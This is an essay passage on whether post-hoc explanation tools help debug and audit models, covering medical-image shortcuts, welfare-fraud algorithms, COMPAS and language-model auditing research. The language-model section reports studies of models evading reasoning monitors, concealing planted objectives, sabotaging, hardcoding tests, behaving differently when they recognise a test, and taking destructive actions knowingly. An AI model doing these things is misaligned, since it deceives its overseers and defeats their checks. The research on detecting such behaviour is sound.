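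The attribution alone is not enough, since it may highlight a tag that the model ignores. To check, the developer cuts the tag from a horse photograph and pastes it onto a photograph of a car. If the prediction changes with the tag, the model uses the tag. Researchers who plant faults use the same kind of test to establish that a model is faulty. The test requires no explanation method, so an explanation mainly helps by suggesting what to change. That help matters most when the developer does not already suspect a fault, which is also where the experimental evidence is weakest.

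Finally, the developer repairs the model. She can remove the tag from the data and retrain, or use one of the methods that suppress it. She then repeats the cut-and-paste test on the new model and checks its accuracy on horses without a tag. Otherwise she can't tell whether the new model has learned to recognize horses or now relies on the hurdles instead.

### From planted faults to unknown ones

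Researchers tend to plant faults that they can score. A tag occupies one place in the image, so they can draw a mask around it and measure how much the map overlaps the mask. Natural shortcuts, such as the contrast of a particular scanner, may be spread over the whole image, and the failures with background blur suggest that maps are much worse at showing these. The same concern applies to shortcuts in medical models and to the hidden objectives that researchers plant in language models.

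Planted shortcuts are also unusually strong. The faulty models in the 2022 study switched their prediction more than 85% of the time when the shortcut appeared, while a model without a planted fault may combine a weak shortcut with several legitimate features. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how common the shortcut is, planting a colored block in anywhere from none to all of each class's training images. It then checks whether the importance an explanation method gives to real concepts falls along with the model's accuracy on images without the block.

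Planted shortcuts are also easy to recognize as irrelevant once a map highlights them, whereas recognizing natural ones may take expert knowledge, as it did with the side markers on chest x-rays. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautioned that results from such evaluations might not transfer to real-world use.

Planting faults lets a researcher count how many the explanations miss. She can't do this with natural faults, because she knows only about the ones somebody has found. The horse photographs may contain other shortcuts that no method has shown, so nobody can calculate the share that explanations have revealed.

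## Audits of deployed prediction models

A hospital may buy software for detecting skin cancer, and a city may rank welfare recipients with a program a consultancy helped build. An auditor checking such a model usually didn't build it and can't replace it today. Rudin's advice is about which model to build or buy, so it doesn't help the auditor check one already in use. Defenders of post-hoc explanation say their tools do. That is true only if the auditor learns something about the model from them that plain testing wouldn't have shown.

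Plain testing means running the model on cases with known outcomes and counting its mistakes, overall and for each group. An auditor can also change one input and rerun the model. This is a post-hoc method too, but it doesn't require attributions, saliency maps or a surrogate. Some of the best-known audits examined research models or simulations. These audits show what a tool can do, but not that it has protected anyone.

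### Why a model fails at another hospital

Early in the pandemic, many researchers published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest x-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) audited networks they had trained in the same way, not software that hospitals were using. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

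The training data made shortcuts almost inevitable. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain's Valencia region. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positive and negative images came from the same region, also did badly on images from elsewhere.

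Testing alone showed that something was wrong. The researchers then ruled out two possible causes. Simpler models did no better, including a logistic regression on 1,024 features a network had extracted from the images. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

Explanations helped the researchers find the likely cause. Besides the side markers, saliency maps highlighted arrows, the image edges, the diaphragm and the heart's outline, where radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19. The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative x-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. These networks changed how opaque the lungs looked, as the disease does, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label.

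The borders and the diaphragm suggested that the classifiers relied on how technicians had positioned the patient. To test this, the researchers moved the collarbones to the top of the image, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

A hospital could have rejected these models based on the Spanish test alone. But that test might have missed some of the shortcuts, because in both datasets patient positioning differed between positive and negative images, and networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the x-ray beam. A model that relies on such features can do well at a new hospital without recognizing the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is an inference, because they showed that networks can detect a patient's sex but not how much the COVID-19 classifiers used it. Still, it is a good argument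 for looking inside a model that has passed an external test.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to find such shortcuts by examining the dataset instead of explaining the model. Each "detective" is a model that responds to one suspicious property, such as image sharpness. If it can tell positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It requires the data and a list of suspected shortcuts, and an outside auditor may have neither.

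### Skin cancer apps and the color of the light

A later audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined models closer to those in use. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, whose journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), covers five classifiers that try to tell melanoma from harmless lesions. Two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were consumer smartphone apps. A third was an academic model whose later version had European approval. The other two were research models: DeepDerm, which is a reproduction of a famous academic classifier, and an imitation of a competition winner.

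The researchers first tested how well the five classifiers performed. Only one of the three test datasets was certain not to overlap with any classifier's training data, and none of the five performed satisfactorily on it. This result alone is reason to be wary of the apps, regardless of what they base their answers on.

To find out what that was, the researchers trained a generative model for each classifier and each of two types of image. They chose this method over saliency maps, which can't show that a classifier reacts to a tint spread over the whole photograph. Each generative model produced two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The training discouraged changes that did not affect the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which,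 and noted which image looked more like melanoma and what differed.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually pushed the output towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's opinion. But the classifiers also reacted to the surrounding skin, including its hair, texture and pinkness. The researchers suspected that the pinkness reflected lighting or camera settings, so they shifted the color of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm made more benign predictions on pinker images, while Scanoma made more malignant ones.

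An app user might therefore get a different answer under different lighting, and nobody would learn this from an accuracy figure. The color test is simple and needs no explanation method, but the researchers got the idea for it from the generated images. They could not test most of the other features this way, because no reliable technique changes skin texture, for example, while leaving everything else the same. For those features, the generated images are the only evidence.

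The dermatologists also often noticed darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions, especially for the classifier trained only on light skin. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier was reacting to skin tone or to poor lighting. An earlier study had tested for differences by skin tone and found that skin classifiers do worse on dark skin. An auditor who has photographs of many skin tones can find this more directly by counting errors. The generated images are more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to test for.

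Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists more than any other classifier, but some others made more accurate predictions. This result is evidence against judging a model by how sensible its reasons look.

### Which input has gone wrong

A model that works when a hospital installs it may fail later because the data change. Lundberg and colleagues proposed using Shapley values to monitor models for such failures. They simulated deployment with past records, although their abstract describes a model "deployed in a hospital". The data covered 147,000 procedures at two hospitals over four years, with 2,185 features per procedure. They trained a model on the first year to predict how long a procedure would take, then ran it on the next three years.

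Instead of dividing up the prediction, they divided up the error. If $L$ is the error on one procedure, $f(x)$ the predicted duration and $y$ the real one, then

$$L(f(x),y)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

Feature $i$ made the prediction more accurate if $\phi_i$ is negative and less accurate if it is positive. Plotting $\phi_i$ over time shows when the feature stops helping. The calculation requires the true outcome, which a hospital has as soon as the procedure ends but a bank may not have for years.

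The researchers give three examples, one of which they inserted themselves:

| Problem | Real or inserted | What the feature's plot showed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 | Inserted | The room 6 feature switched from helping to hurting |
| One hospital's system stops filling in the type of anesthesia | Real, previously unnoticed | A temporary spike in error |
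| New technology and staffing change how long a heart procedure takes | Real, but not a data error | The feature gradually became harmful |

The model's overall error did not reveal the swapped rooms because few procedures took place in them. Monitoring Shapley values therefore has an advantage over monitoring overall error alone, but that is a weak baseline. Counting blank entries in each field would probably have caught the anesthesia problem, and tracking the average error for each room might have caught the swap. Shapley values have the benefit of applying one measure to all 2,185 features and expressing every problem as lost accuracy.

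Replacing the model with an interpretable one would not have prevented any of these problems. A scoring system or an additive model would have received the same blank fields, and its published weights would not have changed. So the argument for monitoring applies to interpretable models as well as black boxes.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Investigators could search a recipient's home, and people sometimes lost their benefits over small errors. The Pulitzer Center quotes a white paper in which Accenture, the consultancy that helped build the system, promised "unbiased citizen outcomes".

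The newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine WIRED tested that promise on the version used in 2020 and 2021. The model combined 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, languages and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Nobody could read it as a whole, but the journalists had the model file and could run it on any data they chose.

First they compared the scores of real people in the training data, such as parents and people without children. Then they made copies of the data in which they changed a single characteristic for everybody, and scored each copy. The second test shows whether the characteristic itself raises the score or merely accompanies something else that does. Lighthouse Reports gives these results:

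| Comparison | Real people | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' share of the high-risk group, relative to their share of the data | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Women's average score, compared with men's | 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Chance of a flag without having passed the Dutch language requirement, compared with having passed | Almost twice | More than 1.5 times |

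Being a parent explained only a small part of parents' high scores. Being a woman had a larger effect than women's scores suggested, because other characteristics partly hid it. When the journalists changed everyone's Dutch to poor in the data, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they changed it to good. Rotterdam later acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

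The city's own explanation of the model was a list of inputs ranked by importance. Age came first and was nearly three times as important as the next input. But a ranking doesn't show whether youth or old age raises the score. The journalists ran the model again and found that youth does, and that age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. They also examined the training data and found that it contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Neither an explanation of the model nor a count of its errors would have shown this.

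According to reporting on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city's own evaluation had also found the model only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud, which alone was a strong argument against using it. The journalists' audit did not stop the model, but it added public evidence of which characteristics raised people's scores, and by how much.

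The journalists' results have two limits. The city refused to say which people in the data had broken the rules, so the journalists couldn't check whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. Changing one input can also produce profiles that match almost no real people, such as a pensioner with a small child. Shapley values have the same weakness when their calculation breaks correlations between inputs. The journalists repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

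The Rotterdam case is good evidence that auditors can examine a black-box model without replacing it, but much weaker evidence for LIME or SHAP, because the journalists got their main findings by editing a column of data and rerunning the model.

### Auditing COMPAS from its scores

ProPublica's journalists could not rerun COMPAS because its owner kept the program secret. One of their two claims about it came from comparing its scores with later arrests. According to Lighthouse Reports' summary, Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label, and white defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to have a low-risk label.

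The other claim was ProPublica's conclusion that COMPAS depended on race. ProPublica had fitted a linear surrogate model to the COMPAS scores and found that race had a weight even with age and criminal history included. Rudin, citing work with Wang and Coker, replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and a linear surrogate may give race a weight to compensate for nonlinearity it can't represent.

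A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a secret program gives 6 points to defendants aged 20 and none to those aged 30 or 40, and never looks at race. The two groups have the same average age, but group A has more people at both extremes:

| | Age 20 | Age 30 | Age 40 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the program | 6 | 0 | 0 | |
| Share of group A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.4 |
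| Share of group B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.2 |

People of the same age always get the same score. The best linear model subtracts 3 points for every ten years of age and adds 1.2 points for belonging to group A, so a journalist would conclude that group A gets higher scores at the same age. The model includes the group term because a straight line can't reproduce the sudden drop in scores after age 20, and group membership helps correct part of the error.

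The objection shows that the surrogate can't establish that COMPAS uses race, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. It also doesn't affect the error counts, which compare scores with arrests and require no assumptions about how the program works. An auditor with access to the program and its inputs could test for the direct use of race, as the journalists did for gender in Rotterdam. When only the scores were available, comparing them with arrests was more reliable than explaining them with a surrogate.

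### Amsterdam's readable model

Rudin writes that bias is much easier to detect and debate with an interpretable model. Amsterdam later tried such a model in its Smart Check program, which flagged welfare applications that might need investigation. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, choose them better and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from small trees. It used only 15 features, none of which recorded gender or ethnic background. The city told residents that the algorithm showed which data had led to a flag.

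The city nevertheless found bias in it, by counting mistakes for each group. These are the figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

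The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the reverse. The figures imply that investigators thought about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When such rates differ, a city generally can't equalize every measure at once. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

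The city then retrained the model, giving more weight in the training data to applicants with Western nationality who had deserved investigation and to those with non-Western nationality who had not. On past applications, this removed most of the difference between the two groups, though it made the model less fair to full-time parents by another measure. In mid-2023 the city tried the new model on incoming applications. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations mostly increased, but the share that were justified barely changed. The city shelved Smart Check that November.

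The threshold for a flag was probably too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. Investigators had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversed bias harder to explain, even though the model was readable. This is partly because error rates depend on who applies as well as on the model, so they can change while every curve in the model stays the same.

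The model's curves also could not have displayed the bias directly, because none of them was for nationality. Smart Check shows that a city that follows Rudin's advice still has to test the model on real applicants, and that such a test can establish whether the model is biased without any explanation of its predictions. This doesn't refute Rudin, who never claimed that readable models are free of bias.

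Some of the disagreement was about the purpose of the system. According to reporting on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website, de Koning, who managed the pilot, described Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. De Zwart, a critic, saw a risk to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. Neither an interpretable model nor a better explanation of a black-box model would settle this disagreement.

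### What access an audit needs

How much an auditor can find out depends at least as much on what the owner hands over as on the explanation method:

| What the auditor has | What she can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and later outcomes | Count errors for each group, fit a surrogate | COMPAS |
| A model she can run, and realistic inputs | Change inputs, compute Shapley values | Rotterdam |
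| The same, with outcomes | Also count errors and trace them to features | The hospital simulation |
| The network's weights, and images | Also make gradient maps and train a generative model against the classifier | The skin cancer apps |
| An owner who runs tests for her | Check whatever the owner agrees to compute | Amsterdam |

For a full audit, an auditor needs to be able to run the model and needs data representative of the people it scores, including their true outcomes and group membership. She also needs to know how the owner collected the training data, since both the x-ray shortcuts and the lack of young people in Rotterdam's data came from that collection. Without the true outcomes, attributions may show that gender raises a score, but not whether the higher score is justified.

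Owners rarely provide all this. Several developers of skin classifiers refused to share their models' weights. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam supplied its model, code and training data. This took nearly two years, and the city released the data by accident, hidden in the source code of a web page of charts. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

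Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. This is a possible compromise, but the journalists had to trust the totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but an auditor dealing with a less cooperative model owner would need someone independent to supervise the tests. The same caution applies to explanations, because an owner who produces them can make a harmful model look harmless.

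A readable model would make part of an audit easier. If a city published a scorecard, anyone could calculate scores and see how changing an input affects them, though publishing it would not reveal the outcomes.

### Faults that nobody found

These audits show that post-hoc tools can find real faults, including a few that nobody was looking for. They can't show what share of faults the tools find, because nobody planted the faults and the total is unknown. The monitoring plots, for example, exposed two real problems among 2,185 features but may have missed others.

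Each method also leaves gaps. The journalists in Rotterdam tested all 315 inputs one at a time, but these form 49,455 pairs and more than five million groups of three. They could try only a few combinations, which they chose partly on the basis of interviews with recipients. The dermatologists could record only differences that they noticed and could put into words, and the researchers acknowledge that they may therefore have missed patterns peculiar to AI.

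The published cases are probably not typical either, because audits that find nothing are less newsworthy and developers who refuse access never appear in the results. A hospital that audits a model and finds no fault therefore can't use these reports to estimate the chance that it missed one.

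## Post-hoc analysis of large language models in use

A city can replace its welfare model with a scorecard, but nobody knows how to build a scorecard that can draft letters, repair software and answer medical questions. Companies trained today's most capable language models for those abilities, not for interpretability. Some developers now build interpretability into language models, but anyone examining the leading ones must do so after training. The reply that deployed models need debugging and auditing as they are is therefore strongest for language models, because even an auditor who would prefer an interpretable model has no equally capable one to switch to.

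Asking a language model for its reasons is the easiest way to explain its answer, but the reply is more text from the same model and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026), models of the Astra class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, which in most cases meant that testers had told them to do so. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the written reasoning.

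### Reading a model's internal states

SHAP and saliency maps score parts of the input. Developers of language models also use tools to examine what the network computes between input and output. At each layer, the network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, the activation vector $h$, which may carry information that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A probe is a small classifier that reads these vectors. For example, a developer can collect activations from honest and dishonest statements and fit a linear model to tell them apart. Like TCAV, the concept test used on x-rays, a probe can only test for concepts that someone has already thought of. It may also detect information that the network carries but doesn't use.

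A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, and most of the weights $a_i$ are zero. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most and give it a name, such as "AI regulation". Rudin's fidelity objection applies both to the sum, because it only approximates $h$, and to the name, because it is an interpretation.

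Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The developer adds a vector to $h$ while the model is writing and sees how the text changes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) computed one such vector from the difference between activations for honest and dishonest responses. Like cutting the source tag out of a horse photograph, steering tests whether something affects the output, in this case an internal state. But it can create false leads, because models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

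### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a planted-fault experiment as a game. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They trained the language model on the documents, then trained it to exploit the biases and not to reveal that it was doing so.

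Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. The exercise involved behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the successes largely to having samples of the training data, and notes that the team without them failed.

The result is weaker evidence for internal tools because the training data included documents that described the biases outright. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident would probably have no such documents in its training data. Four teams are also too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

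AI agents can replay the game many times because they start each run without knowing the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further tests. However, Anthropic developed the agents on the same game, so the rates may not be representative.

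Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. After they trained it not to disclose its objective, it almost never did, even when the automated questioner already knew the objective. The researchers then examined the 20 most active features of a ready-made sparse autoencoder. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding a country's population in parentheses or using needless decimals.

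The researchers, however, knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor who didn't know the objective could easily have overlooked it. The researchers did not run a game with teams, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

### Two findings from inside Claude

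Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they measured how a small change in the activation affects the final layer, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix $J_\ell$ gives

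$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

where $W_U$ is the model's own matrix for turning the final layer into a score for each word or word fragment. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the output.

In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as a test. Removing these representations could bring out previously absent malicious behavior. A developer who looked only at the original behavior would have recorded a pass. The intervention is better evidence than the words alone because it changed the model's behavior.

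The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that, like the one in the auditing game, was trained to exploit reward models. But the basic version of the lens covers only concepts that fit into a single vocabulary entry, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely.

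The other finding comes from a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described internal methods as tools it had experimented with. By June, it was using them to support a substantive conclusion about Claude Mythos 5. It reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive".

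Nobody could tell from the actions alone whether the model had failed to register a limit or had registered it and gone ahead. Stating the limit more clearly might fix only the first problem. The finding helps identify the kind of fault more than it changes the overall verdict, and Anthropic still judged the model's behavior roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

### Whether prompting would have found it anyway

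An internal tool is worth its cost only if it finds something that talking to the model wouldn't. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested this on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behavior. These are its success rates with ordinary chat alone and with one tool added:

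| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behavior found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the auditor's helper has written | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal states. A second language model writes varied prompts, and the auditor reads the results.

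The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents about the behavior and given the weaker of two kinds of training against disclosing it, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. For one model that opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the auditor's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but prompting with prewritten openings found the behavior in 15.

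The auditor was partly at fault. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of such problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about coding. A better auditor might have followed up on those features.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for models' explanations of their own decisions. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden decision tree over ten named fields. They trained some models to state the true rule, some to state a false one, and some to give no explanation. An AI auditor received ten decisions, with or without a tool's output, and had to predict further ones.

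When the model's stated rule was true, asking the model for it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the stated rule was false or missing, gradient-based attribution, an older method that scores the input fields, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders, which are designed to reveal internal concepts, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients tracked which fields drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in the prompt.

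They also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Suppose the auditor has the past decisions $D$ and the model's own explanation $V$, and wants to predict the output $Y$ for a new input $X$. Adding a tool's output $W$ can raise her best possible accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond what she already has. If $I$ is 0.02 in natural units, the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully and completely, the gain is zero.

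Prompting may become less effective as models get better at recognizing tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, possibly based on interpretability. This difficulty is a reason to develop tools that examine models' internals, but it isn't evidence that the current ones are good enough.

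### Findings without an answer key

Planting a behavior in a model may make it too easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of tools that examine a model's internals, including the Jacobian lens, still varied widely with the training method.

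Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to detect in a second model trained on the first one's outputs. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern might differ in larger ones. Still, the results cast doubt on detection rates from tests that add the quirk at the end of training, as most benchmarks do.

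When researchers haven't planted a behavior in a model, they have no known correct explanation to check a tool's output against. No one can look up whether Mythos 5 was "aware" of breaking a rule, and "aware" is itself the researchers' interpretation of numbers. Researchers can instead test whether a tool helps predict what the model will do, since anyone can check a prediction by running the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) rates tools by comparing a predictor that has the tool with one that doesn't. It also warns that gains measured on planted behaviors may not carry over to natural ones. A correct prediction would show that the tool is useful, but not that its account of the model's internal states is right.

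### Developers who audit themselves

The company that trains a model usually also chooses the tests, runs them and publishes the results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind test of Anthropic's audit. They gave the auditor five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor, who does the same job in real audits, identified all five correctly within two hours.

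The automated part of the audit flagged only one saboteur on its own. There were incriminating transcripts for the other two, but they were lost among the thousands being summarized. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and the audit relied on behavior, so the result doesn't show that internal tools would catch a model that conceals its aims.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators in that card are mostly from the same model family as Opus 4.8. If they share its assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence. The critique argues that the card states some verdicts more confidently than its methods warrant, but it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

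Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for which it invited experts including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. But testing the method on an open model doesn't confirm what Anthropic found in Claude, whose weights are not public.

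### Whether Rudin's argument reaches language models

Rudin's claim that interpretable models usually predict about as well as black-box models concerns structured data and doesn't carry over to writing or conversation. Her main policy proposal wouldn't forbid general language models, because it applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

The call to abandon black-box models does apply to some uses of large language models. If a bank gives a language model ten fields from a loan application and asks for a yes or no, a scorecard may do just as well. With the language model, the bank would lose a rule it could easily read, as the models in *Pando* illustrate. Each one followed a decision tree that would fit on a single page, yet the auditor struggled to recover the rule from the network.

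A hospital that uses a language model to summarize patients' notes has no scorecard that could do the task instead. Rudin's fidelity objection still applies, since a list of active features leaves out much of the model's computation and may misdescribe the rest. The hospital's safest course is to compare a sample of summaries with the original notes, which its staff can do without understanding the model's internal states.

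## What practitioners use explanations for and what the law requires

Defenders of post-hoc explanation mostly have developers in mind, while laws on explanation mostly protect people affected by a model's decisions. In practice, organizations have provided explanations for developers far more often than for those people.

### Engineers come first

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organizations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools, and they described what they hoped to get from such tools. The other thirty or so described how their organizations used explanations. At these organizations, the most common users were engineers checking a model before release, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. The people affected by a model's decisions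 seldom saw an explanation.

Attributions were the most popular technique, and Shapley values were the most popular kind. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation. Of the eight uses the study describes in detail, five served engineers and three served staff who worked with the model's output.

The organizations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Explanations often contradicted what domain experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Such a contradiction can help an engineer find a fault but is of little use to a customer. Some methods were also too slow to run in real time, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and certain explanations could reveal private data.

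One organization gave loan officers a loan model's attributions and evaluated those attributions by completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that an officer who used complete attributions to advise an applicant could still mislead her.

These interviews support the claim that developers use explanations for debugging, but they don't show that the debugging works. In Kaur and colleagues' later experiment, practitioners with interpretability tools did worse than those without. The interview sample was also unusual, since most organizations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practices for AI, and about half were academic or non-profit.

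There is little newer evidence. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Debugging was a goal for 52.9% of them, understanding patterns in data for 58.8%, and increasing trust for 58.8%. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned complying with regulations. Debugging therefore remains common, but the survey covered goals and the earlier interviews mainly covered users, so comparing them can't show a trend. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommenders, still cites Bhatt and colleagues for the finding that engineers mainly use explanations for debugging and development.

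*Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) also concludes from surveys that developers are a suitable audience for explanations, but warns that experienced developers may use them mainly to confirm what they already suspect. If so, explanations help least with faults that developers don't suspect, and they were also weakest on such faults in the planted-fault experiments.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

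One company told Bhatt and colleagues that it had to "show your work" to customers when deciding whether to lend to them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants the right to know the specific reasons. Lenders usually send a few standard phrases, known as reason codes.

A lender with a black-box model can derive these codes from Shapley attributions. For the applicant whose attributions were +12 for debt, +6 for a short credit history and −3 for income, the lender drops income, which counted in her favor, ranks the other two, and translates them into phrases such as "debts too high" and "credit history too short". With a linear scorecard, the lender can get the same ranking without SHAP by multiplying each feature's weight by the applicant's difference from the average for that feature.

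Translating Shapley values into reason codes discards the numbers, so the applicant can't see how much each feature mattered. The codes also depend on the choice of value function, and a conditional one may lead the lender to cite a feature the model doesn't use. To tell the applicant how far to reduce her debts, the lender would have to rerun the model with different debt figures, which would give her a counterfactual as well as a reason.

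### The European right to an explanation

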